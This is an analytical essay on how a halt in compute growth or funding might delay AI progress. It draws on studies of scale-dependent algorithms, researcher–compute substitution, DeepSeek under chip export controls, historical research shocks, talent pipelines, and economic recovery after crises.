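In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

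The researchers first changed a small modern Transformer one component at a time. The components included how each artificial neuron responds, how the network keeps track of word order, the steps that keep its internal signals within a stable range, and how the network is adjusted during training. For each version, they measured how much compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

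Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns). At a modest level of accuracy, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a higher level, which both designs needed more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers was therefore scale-dependent. A modern Transformer and one with older components improved at almost the same rate as compute increased, so the later refinements they tested were not scale-dependent.

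Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6. The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to very small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over the same period, less than it gained from better hardware.

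The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 2023 training runs were more than 10,000 times as large as the tests. If the difference in slope between the two designs were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have spent much less effort tuning LSTMs for large amounts of text, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also gain more from scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, so the pattern probably isn't unique to these tests.

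The factor of 3.7 for Chinchilla comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice. The study also covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, and it does not test the effect of better data.

### The Chicago study and its critics

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago research group XLab, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It estimated the gains from well-known innovations using the papers that introduced them. By its estimates, the Transformer cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each word, cut it 7- to 11-fold. It classed both as dependent on large amounts of compute. Two refinements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by only about 1.7-fold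 each.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the researchers, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. He argues that the most valuable methods take a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

The group's own experiments are weaker evidence. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added one innovation at a time. Two methods that they considered compute-dependent made the smaller model much less efficient to train and the larger one only slightly less efficient. With sparse attention, one of the two, training was 0.52 times as efficient as without it on the smaller model and 0.96 times as efficient on the larger. Neither method produced a gain at either size. Three methods that were supposed to work equally well at any scale together made training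 3.5 times as efficient on the smaller model but only 1.8 times as efficient on the larger, so their benefit also depended on scale, but it shrank as the model grew. Results from two models that differ in size by a factor of about two cannot show what would happen at the frontier.

A commenter on Josephson's forum version of the summary raised a more basic objection. The other compute-dependent method in the tests, multi-query attention, is meant to make finished models cheaper to run, so its effect on training shows little about its value. Researchers first demonstrated it, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts networks in runs of about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly an hour on a single H100. The commenter argued that a method need not work equally well in small experiments, as long as researchers can use them to predict that it will work in large ones. Such predictions are sometimes possible.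 Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousandth of the size.

When the researcher Tom Davidson raised a similar objection, Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. A small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can afford.

The critics have the stronger argument about discovery, and Barnett's count supports them. But their objection doesn't affect the finding that the Transformer saves more compute in larger runs. Even the first commenter expects discovery to slow if compute falls, and guesses that with a fifth of the compute, the same researchers would improve algorithms about half as fast. This is close to the survey answer that the AI Futures forecasters used, which implies a 1.9-fold slowdown for the same cut.

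### Progress when training runs stay the same size

Ho finds the evidence for scale dependence persuasive but incomplete. In February 2026 he noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which should not have happened if better algorithms helped only in larger runs. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation, since companies now spend billions of dollars on it. His best guess is that better software, including data and training after the main run, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, but his 80 percent range is 2-fold to 50-fold.

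Some of the improvement in data also depends on compute. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so a shock that delays the next large model also delays the smaller models that could learn from it.

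The clearest example of progress at a fixed level of capability may be in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, or about 1.9-fold a year, came from improvements that did not require larger training runs.

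Byrnes roughly breaks that factor down into 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for using the hardware more fully. The hardware gain is limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. He says he wrote the essay quickly and is not an expert, so the breakdown is a guess, but the overall saving does not depend on it. Nanochat shows that many improvements work at small scale, but it builds on seven years of research by people whose compute was growing rapidly, and they might not have found those improvements as quickly with less compute.

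Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in training compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold if training runs grew as they did, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, which is a doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. The nanochat comparison also gives a doubling about every 13 months, but the agreement is partly coincidence because the gains have different sources. Forethought's figure comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, which GPT-2 already used, while most of Byrnes's comes from data and other later improvements.

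The 13-month doubling might therefore not last at fixed compute without another change as important as the Transformer. Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. They assume that mixture-of-experts networks cut the compute needed by a constant factor of 2, but two studies that Forethought cites found factors of 7 and 20 in much larger runs. There is no comparable measurement for reasoning models. These models learn by trial and error, and training can reward a model only when it succeeds. Small models may succeed too rarely, so this method probably needs scale as well.

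### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A company that loses experiment compute could hire more researchers to design fewer, better experiments. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and extra researchers can replace much of the lost compute. Below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers can replace less of it. At zero, extra researchers can't replace any of the lost compute, just as extra drivers can't replace missing lorries.

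The table below shows what this would mean for a company that loses 90% of its experiment compute. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula and assumes that compute and researchers were equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | Research effort left with the same staff | Staff needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46 percent | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32 percent | 10 times as many |
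| 0 | 10 percent | No number would be enough |

The first and last rows correspond to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu (2025) got from the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured research compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

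The answers differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while large experiments became more expensive. As calculations became cheaper, companies used far more compute per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But the price of an experiment near the size of their largest models rose because those models grew so fast. Companies paid for such experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

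Both results are uncertain, partly because the study has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In their second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements.

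The second result is also less bad for a company facing a compute shock than it sounds. Whitfill and Wu count large experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. If a shock halves both, the company can still run as many experiments near the size of its largest new model, because that model is smaller too. The number falls only if the company cuts experiments to protect its main training run, or if it wants methods for models as large as those it trained before the shock.

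Even with an elasticity of 2.58, a company whose compute was cut tenfold would need two and a half times as many staff to restore its research, which it could not afford if it had run out of money.

### US chip controls and DeepSeek

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China provide a rough natural experiment, because they limit compute for one group of developers but not another. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800 chips. Meta used about 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many, on more powerful H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse.

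Much of this elevenfold gap probably has causes other than the restrictions. The models came out about five months apart, and even at Ho's tenfold annual rate, better software would account for only a 2.6-fold saving. Much of the rest probably reflects Meta's choice of design. Llama 3.1 uses all of its parameters for every word, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts network, uses only some of its own. The hours also cover only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments, so even if DeepSeek's method saves a great deal of training compute, these figures don't show how much compute it took to develop.

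Experts draw opposite conclusions from cases like this. Barnett thinks that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because the chips those countries already have are enough for most of the research. Josephson expects the controls to slow it, because they make it harder to find and confirm the methods that work best at large scale. He points out that DeepSeek's most important methods were of this kind.

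One reason for caution is that Chinese developers may have lost less compute than the rules suggest. They could use chips they bought before the restrictions, rent computers abroad or buy smuggled chips. But DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

A more important difficulty is that DeepSeek could learn from competitors who faced no such limits. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett counted in DeepSeek-V3, the company had developed only 5 itself. DeepSeek also came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months. Ho suspects that distillation helped, though he doesn't think it fully explains how DeepSeek caught up. Followers can also benefit without copying. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that training models to reason works, nobody else had to use compute to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing.

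A rough calculation shows how far behind a developer with less compute should be if it doesn't learn from the leaders. Suppose Chinese developers together had 7 percent of the leaders' compute, the ratio between Huawei's Horinger data centre and the world's largest, and everyone's compute grew fivefold a year. Their compute would be about 20 months behind. If their algorithms were as good as the leaders' and efficiency tripled every year, their models would be about 12 months behind. If better algorithms came only with more compute, their models would also be about 20 months behind. A lag of only a few months would suggest that they have more than 7 percent of the leaders' compute or are learning from the leaders.

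The controls are therefore better evidence about a shock that hits one company or country than about a worldwide one. If OpenAI alone lost its funding, it could still follow Anthropic and Google, but there would be nobody ahead to follow if all the leading developers lost compute at once.

### Two years or ten

The length of the shock matters because some effects of lost compute build up slowly, and adapting to it also takes time. The table shows what each finding would imply if compute stopped growing for two or ten years.

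| Finding | Two-year shock | Ten-year shock |
|---|---|---|
| About half of Barnett's innovations needed little compute | Researchers keep finding methods but can confirm fewer at large scale | The cost of discovery keeps rising, so more and more methods are out of reach |
| Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer saves more in larger runs | Further savings arrive up to two years late | They arrive up to ten years late |
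| Matching GPT-2 became about 1.9 times cheaper each year in Byrnes's example, apart from hardware | A further saving of nearly fourfold | About 700-fold if the pace holds, which is doubtful |
| An elasticity of 2.58 between compute and researchers | A company with money can make up much of the loss by hiring | Hiring can keep research going, but somebody has to pay for it |
| An elasticity near zero | Hiring helps little | The number of large experiments sets the pace of research |
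| DeepSeek stayed close to the leaders | One company can lose compute and still follow the others | After a worldwide shock, there is no leader to follow |

For the two-year shock, the delay should fall between the 1.2 and 2 years calculated at the start of this section. If algorithms improved at half their usual pace while compute was frozen, as Forethought's doubling times suggest, the delay would be about 1.6 years. Researchers would not have to rediscover the scale-dependent methods they already use, because the savings from those methods would grow again as soon as training runs did. Forethought adds that methods researchers had missed would become easier to notice in larger runs. It argues that even a badly built Transformer would now outperform an LSTM by too much for anyone to overlook.

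The same arithmetic gives a delay of 6 to 10 years for a ten-year freeze. The lower figure assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the old rate for a decade with no growth in experiment compute. If each discovery makes the next one harder, as in Jones's model, that rate would fall and the delay would probably be closer to 10 years.

But a decade would also give researchers time to change what they look for. Barnett expects scarcity to push them towards smaller experiments and methods that suit smaller systems, and Sanderson and colleagues expect more work on methods that don't need scale. While compute was growing fivefold a year, a company had little reason to search for an algorithm that was better only at a fixed size, since its next training run would be much larger. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are. Two years would hardly be long enough to develop a new design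 and persuade companies to adopt it, but ten years might be. The Transformer went from a paper to the basis of nearly every leading language model in less than ten years.

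## Researchers and data when the money stops

Researchers can use a long compute freeze to look for new designs only if somebody keeps paying them. A company that runs out of money may have to lay them off and stop buying data, even while its chips are running. How long this delays progress depends on how much of its staff and data the company still has when the money returns, and how quickly it can replace the rest.

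A field can lose talent when researchers take jobs elsewhere, students choose other subjects, or teams break up and lose knowledge nobody wrote down, such as why an earlier training run failed. Layoffs are visible at once, but a drop in new student numbers may go unnoticed until their class graduates.

### Cutting staff before compute

Anthropic's accounts show why a company short of money might cut researchers and data before compute. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so it spent about $17 billion. Of that, $8.95 billion went to compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The other $8 billion paid for things such as staff, data and marketing. Since Anthropic could not easily escape its compute commitments,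 cutting total spending by a fifth would mean cutting that $8 billion by about 42 percent.

Anthropic does not seem close to this. It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*), and its share sale has since brought in far more. But other companies have cut staff while spending heavily on chips. In July, before the sell-off, Amazon was cutting jobs in the team behind its most capable models during a $200 billion investment drive (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Layoffs Continue*, 2026). In October Microsoft offered buyouts to some 60,000 workers, about a quarter of its staff, as it tried to balance its AI investments against its wage bill (Los Angeles Times, *The meltdown in high-tech and science jobs has happened before*, 2026). The article does not give the number of researchers among them.

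### German science after 1933

The best historical evidence on whether a company would take longer to recover from losing people or losing equipment comes from German universities. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents, and about a decade later Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities. Some science departments lost many of their scientists while others lost none, and bomb damage was just as uneven, so the departments that escaped give an idea of how the others would have done without the losses.

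In the short run, a 10 percent loss of scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, while a 10 percent loss of facilities reduced it by 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from the average.) If output follows a bell curve, losing the scientists moves an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and losing the facilities moves it to the 48th.

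The difference in duration was even greater. Bombed departments had caught up by the 1960s, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals. This is a clear case of hysteresis, since the effect remained 35 years after the Nazi government fell. Losing leading scientists did especially large damage, probably in part because good scientists want to work with each other, which makes the best people harder to replace once they leave.

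Many of the scientists dismissed from their departments emigrated and continued their work in Britain or the United States, so the comparison overstates the damage to worldwide research. It may also understate how much equipment matters to AI research, because much of the physics and mathematics of the 1930s needed little more than an office, while AI researchers need large numbers of chips. The results are good evidence that teams recover slowly, but they don't show that losing compute is a minor problem.

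### Sudden cuts in US research grants

Funding cuts are usually less drastic than mass dismissals. In 2004 the US government cut the university computer science budget of DARPA, its defence research agency, from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied how sudden cuts of about this size affect researchers.

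They followed about 18,000 people at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017, linking grant payments to tax records, patents and publications. They then looked for narrow fields in which federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40 percent, and compared people in those fields with people whose fields had no such cut. On average, the cuts had these effects:

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
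| Researcher's total funding | Down 14 percent |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29 percent |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down about 80 percent |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Number of publications | Down about 15 percent |
| Chance of working at a university | Down about 30 percent |

Most of the extra patents were narrow, and other inventors rarely cited them. The missing publications tended to be basic research that other scientists would have cited often. Babina and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the change of funder, because a company that pays for research usually wants to own the results. When a private firm owned a patent, that firm had funded the research in more than 40 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent expected by chance. A funding shock can therefore reduce what researchers share even if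 they do just as much work. This would matter in AI, where developers such as DeepSeek build on methods that others have published.

In a typical year, about 35 percent of the affected people worked at a university, rather than the 50 percent expected without the funding cuts. More of them started or joined new businesses outside high technology, a category that includes coffee shops. An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money*, found that losing federal funding also made people more likely to join established companies. Their wages did not change significantly, so many probably found decent jobs, but some of these jobs would have made little use of their research training.

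The effects lasted much longer than the cuts. Patenting was still higher five years later, and the fall in start-ups grew over time. But people who had won a grant shortly before the cut were largely unaffected. This suggests that a laboratory with enough cash to pay its researchers through a short shock could avoid much of the lasting damage.

The fall in start-ups is uncertain. Graduate students and postdocs account for most of it, and even for them the 95 percent interval just includes zero. The publication data come from PubMed, a mainly biomedical database, so they provide little evidence about computer science.

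### The science cuts of 2025–2026

The Trump administration's cuts to federal research funding test the same question more broadly. The Los Angeles Times opinion column argues, without giving a figure, that the cuts in biomedical research have caused job losses that may last for years. It also reports that as much as $1 billion of the University of California's government funding is still at risk.

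The full effect on research will take longer to appear. In Babina and colleagues' data, publications began to fall only two or three years after a cut, so cuts made in 2025 would start to reduce publications in 2027 or 2028. The damage could also be greater this time, because cuts across many fields leave far more researchers looking for private money at once than cuts to one narrow field did.

### AI jobs since October

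AI-related shares lost about $4 trillion in the week to 20 November, according to World Journal's *AI股災蒸發4兆美元 矽谷科技熱潮降溫 退休金大受影響*, a Chinese-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting. It says start-ups may hire more slowly if investors hold back. An investment manager quoted in NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) thinks AI could be out of favour through 2027. Both the hiring slowdown and the loss of favour are expectations, and nobody appears to have published a count of AI researchers hired or laid off since the sell-off began.

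Wider employment figures are a poor substitute for figures on researchers. US technology employers announced 85,411 job cuts between January and April, a third more than a year earlier, but those announcements came months before the sell-off and the count covers every kind of job. Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* reports that employers have slowed entry-level hiring, with a growing gap between young people in occupations exposed to AI and those in others. That trend also has causes other than the sell-off. If it spread to research, fewer graduates would get the first job in which they learn how a large training run works.

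Doctoral entry figures can't show an effect yet either. Students who started in autumn 2026 applied long before October, so the first class that could respond to the sell-off will start in autumn 2027.

Lower share prices reduce the pay of researchers who are paid partly in shares. A researcher who receives $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares each year loses 30 percent of her pay if the share price halves. She may be more willing to leave, although rivals' shares have probably fallen too. Others may stay longer. World Journal notes that some employees who planned to retire early will have to reconsider.

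### How much of this applies to AI

Frontier AI research is concentrated in a few companies, so it is especially important to distinguish one company's loss of researchers from the field's. Suppose a company lays off 200 of its 1,000 researchers and its rivals hire 150 of them. The company has lost a fifth of its researchers, but the field has lost only 50. If all the leading companies cut staff at once, most of the 200 would have to look elsewhere, and few other employers have enough compute for frontier research. A mathematician who emigrated in 1933 did not have this problem, because he could continue his work with pencil and paper.

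High pay probably makes the best-known researchers easier to keep. Even a company in trouble can afford to keep a few dozen people it considers essential, and many of them have enough savings to wait for better times or start companies. The large fall in start-ups among university researchers may therefore not carry over to AI. But if a company keeps its best-known researchers and lays off everyone they work with, those researchers could become much less productive.

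Layoffs can also help the rest of the field. California law makes it hard for a company to stop former staff from joining a competitor. Those staff may not take code or trade secrets, but they keep their general skills and judgement. A laid-off researcher who knows which approaches don't work can save her next employer from repeating expensive failures. The field benefits in this way only if she stays in AI, as some researchers did under other job titles in earlier downturns.

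The more people share a piece of unwritten knowledge, the less likely a company is to lose it when staff leave. If half a team leaves at random, something only one person knew has an even chance of being lost, while something three people knew has about a one in eight chance. But layoffs are rarely random, and when a company closes a whole team, it keeps only what the team wrote down.

AI laboratories keep extensive written records, including code, experiment logs and internal discussions, and have AI systems that can search those records and do some of the research. German universities had none of this in 1933, so an AI team should be able to recover faster than they did. After a shock of two or three years, the field would probably still have most of its experienced researchers. Individual companies could lose a much larger share of theirs, and the damage would grow if companies stopped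 hiring young people for longer.

### The student pipeline

Students choose a subject in response to the job market, but the market has changed by the time they graduate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many young Americans went into science because they had heard that the country needed scientists. By 1972, government funding and hiring had dried up, and a journalist visiting MIT found angry graduates with no work in the fields they had trained for. Conversely, if a lack of jobs puts students off, companies may face a shortage of graduates years after the jobs have returned.

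A US doctorate often takes about six years. If half as many people as usual started one in AI each year from 2027 to 2029, half as many would finish each year from 2033 to 2035. If 1,500 people normally finish each year and the field would otherwise have had 20,000 researchers in 2035, it would be 2,250 short, or 11 percent. If thePhD workforce normally grew by 10 percent a year, this would put it a little over a year behind.

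This delay would shrink over time because the missing researchers would become a smaller share of the field as it grew, even if later classes were no larger than planned. Companies could also fill much of the gap sooner by recruiting physicists, mathematicians and software engineers. A shortage would have to last through many classes of students to slow AI research permanently, especially since growth in staff has contributed much less to recent progress than growth in compute.

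For several years after a shock, companies would be more likely to have too many graduates than too few. Students who began during the boom would keep graduating until the early 2030s. If nobody in AI hired them, they would go into other work, and some would be hard to attract back.

### Data already collected and data still to buy

A company can cheaply store the text and images it has already collected and train on them again when it has more compute. A few licences may expire, and text about recent events or software goes out of date, but most of the data should still be usable even after a ten-year shock.

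A compute freeze also makes this stock last longer. When compute grows fivefold a year, the data needed for a training run grows only about 2.2-fold. After a three-year freeze, a training run needs about an eleventh of the data it would have needed if compute had kept growing at that rate. People also keep writing during the freeze, although AI may write a growing share of new web pages.

Data that companies have to keep paying for is more vulnerable. They pay experts to write examples of good answers and programmers to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of practice tasks. According to Ho's guide, companies spend billions of dollars on better data, but press summaries of Anthropic's prospectus give no separate figure for its data spending. Anything Anthropic pays outsiders for data is probably part of the $8 billion it spent on everything except compute in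 the first half of 2026.

Training environments become less useful as models improve, even though the software still works. In a common form of training, a model tries the same task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. If every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. The variance between attempts is greatest when the model succeeds half the time, and about 25 times smaller when it succeeds 99 percent of the time. A company that keeps improving its models therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks. If progress stops for lack of compute, its existing tasks stay useful.

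The other continuing source of data is records of use. When customers use a model, the developer can see which tasks they give it, where it fails and which answers they reject. Contracts and privacy settings may prevent the developer from training on customers' text, but its researchers can still learn what to fix from complaints and error rates.

This feedback tends to fall along with revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each unit of text a model processes, so if prices stay the same and those customers spend half as much, the models process half as much text. The Indian Express reports that a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September, and the feedback from those customers probably grew substantially too. A fall in spending would reverse that growth and leave less money to pay experts for examples that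 could replace the lost feedback.

However, losing half the feedback removes less than half its value. A failure that used to occur 10,000 times a week would still occur 5,000 times, which is enough for researchers to notice and study. Rare failures would be harder to detect. If one that happened twice a week now happened only once, researchers might take twice as long to recognise it as a pattern. The customers who leave may also be the ones with the most unusual tasks, which would make the remaining feedback less varied. If they move to a competitor, the competitor gets their feedback instead.

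### How fast each input decays

Trained models and published methods survive a funding stop most easily. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. As long as someone keeps a copy, the model keeps its abilities, though its knowledge goes out of date. Published methods survive because thousands of people have the papers.

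The table compares these with data, teams and students. The times are rough estimates, except in the German case, and all assume that money and chips are available again when rebuilding starts.

| Input | How fast it decays | How fast it can be rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No loss if copies exist, but their knowledge starts to date within months | Months to train a similar model, if the team is still there |
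| Published methods | Almost no loss | Days to find a paper, but often months to make its method work at scale |
| Text already collected | Very slowly, as facts date and licences expire | Months for most web text, but some deleted pages are gone for good |
| Expert examples and training environments | As fast as models master them | Months, once the company can pay experts again |
| Records of use | New records fall as soon as customers leave, and old ones date as products change | As fast as customers return |
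| Teams | Within months of large layoffs | One to three years if members are still in the field, but possibly decades after losing leading scientists, as in Waldinger's German departments |
| Student pipeline | Fewer graduates about six years after fewer students start | About six years after student numbers recover, or sooner by recruiting from other fields |

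## When lost ground is made up and when it is not

Once money and chips returned, AI companies could probably rebuild most of what a contraction had cost them within a few years. A temporary contraction would therefore slow progress permanently only if something kept growth down after it had ended. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

1. The contraction pulls research inputs, mainly compute and staff, below their no-shock path.
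2. Afterwards, these inputs do not return to their earlier growth rate.
3. Nothing else makes up for the missing growth.
4. Without the shock, the inputs would have kept growing faster than they do after it.

If all four are true, the result is slower growth. If any of them is false, the outcome is milder.

### Testing the premises

Whether research inputs fall (premise 1) depends mainly on how long the contraction lasts. Data centres under construction would keep adding compute for a while, so research might stay on its no-shock path if finance recovered within a few months. A contraction of several years would almost certainly put it below that path.

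It is harder to argue that inputs never regain their old growth rate (premise 2), because a temporary contraction ends by definition. If research compute stands still for two years and then resumes its usual fivefold annual growth, it stays two years behind its no-shock path. To return to that path within four years of the freeze ending, it would have to grow about elevenfold a year. A weaker premise would be enough only in Romer's model, which the evidence on research productivity counts against.

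A substitute could make up for the missing compute (premise 3), but it can restore the growth rate only if it keeps growing. A company that doubles its research staff once gets one boost, then progress slows again. Doubling the staff every year would turn 1,000 researchers into a million in ten years. AI that does research is the only substitute that might grow fast enough. If it did, the shock would again cause only a constant delay.

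Finally, the shock causes slower growth only if growth would otherwise have been faster (premise 4). That is plausible for the next few years. But once AI spending can no longer outgrow the economy, compute will grow only about 1.5-fold a year even without a shock. If compute eventually grows at that same rate after a shock, the lasting effect is a constant delay. For a permanent slowdown, AI spending would have to keep growing more slowly than the economy, or chips would have to keep improving more slowly than they would have otherwise. Either claim is much stronger than the claim that investors will lose interest for a few years.

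### National economies after crises

*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) estimated how output moves in the years after a crisis, using a large set of rich and poor countries, and found that the losses were highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, but there was no significant rebound after financial crises. These results count against economists' traditional view that unusually fast growth after a recession brings output back to its old trend.

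*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) summarizes Cerra and Saxena's earlier work on 190 countries, which found that the lasting loss of output depended on the kind of crisis. Output stayed 5 percent lower after balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10 percent lower after banking crises, and 15 percent lower when both happened together. Growth then returned to its long-run rate, so this is evidence of a lasting drop in the level of output, not of slower long-run growth.

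A 10 percent loss sets an economy that grows 2 percent a year back by about five years, but it sets research inputs that triple every year back by only five weeks. The percentages therefore don't carry over to AI, but the finding that lost ground may never be made up is still useful.

Comparing output after a crisis with output during an unsustainable boom overstates the loss. Cerra and Saxena found that countries do not typically boom before crises and recessions, but the same may not be true of AI, since hyperscalers' capital expenditure had more than doubled in the year before the sell-off.

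Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, show that standard estimates of this kind are highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how output normally behaves. An error in the assumed year-to-year pattern carries forward and can distort the estimated loss many years later. They prefer to estimate the loss at each later date directly, correcting for the bias that arises when the method also allows for lasting differences between countries. Their statistical objection makes the size of the losses less certain, but it does not show that economies recover.

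Cerra and Saxena (2017) later found permanent losses, on average, after all types of recession. Redrawing the trend can hide such losses. After 2008, economists lowered their estimates of what the US economy could produce until they matched actual output, so the gap closed without the lost output returning. AI forecasters could make the same mistake by fitting a new trend line to the years after a slump. AI would soon appear to be back on trend, even if it were still two years behind the old one.

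### Research and adoption after 2008

These losses may last partly because companies in a recession spend less on research and adopt new technologies more slowly. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation for the United States in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*.

Across 26 technologies that spread in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 2003, from tufted carpets to CT scanners, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grew roughly 3.7 percentage points a year more slowly when GDP per person was 1 percent below its trend. During the downturn of 2008–2009, the spread of three internet technologies among British companies slowed by 75 percent, then recovered to about 10 percent below its average speed.

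They then built a model of the US economy in which productivity depends on research and adoption, and fitted it to data from 1984 to 2008. They used the model, with further data up to 2015, to work out why productivity dropped about 8 percentage points relative to its trend between 2005 and 2015. Weaker research and slower adoption accounted for about 6 of those points. From the end of 2007, nearly all of the decline from these two causes came from the financial shock, which worked mainly by slowing adoption.

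Productivity began to fall behind around 2004 or 2005, before the financial crisis, which is a problem for this explanation. Anzoategui and colleagues attribute the early decline to less productive research after the 2001 recession. Research spending also fell then, by about 20 percent in both the computer and software industries. Nobody records total US spending on adoption, so the researchers had to estimate it with their model. How much each cause contributed is therefore less certain than the fall in productivity itself.

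The model fixes the long-run growth rate, so a temporary shock can slow growth for years but eventually leaves only a lower level. A loss of 8 points over ten years still looks like slower growth at the time. Because the long-run rate is fixed, the study supports a long delay but cannot show whether growth stays lower permanently.

Some of the lost ground may be recoverable. After the recession, the model's stock of technologies that companies had not yet adopted was larger than at any other time since 1984, so productivity could grow faster once adoption picked up. After the 1981–82 recession, by contrast, output recovered quickly with no tangible effect on productivity. Anzoategui and colleagues credit this largely to aggressive government spending and monetary policy.

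### What could prolong an AI slump

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI developers pay for their work largely with outside investment, which is based on what investors expect rather than on current revenue. A loss of confidence can therefore reinforce itself. With less money, a company buys less compute, its models fall behind, it earns less, and raising money becomes harder.

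No one knows how long investors would stay away, since the sell-off is only about two months old. Anzoategui and colleagues suggest that large companies may soon have been able to borrow normally again after 2008, while households and smaller companies still had difficulty. A similar pattern in AI would favour Amazon over CoreWeave.

Chip-makers could prolong a slump by cancelling factories. If this only makes each new factory open two years late, the result is a constant delay. Growth would stay slower only if the industry lost so much experience that every later generation of chips took longer to develop. Something like this seems to have happened to builders of nuclear power stations, but there is no comparable evidence for AI chips.

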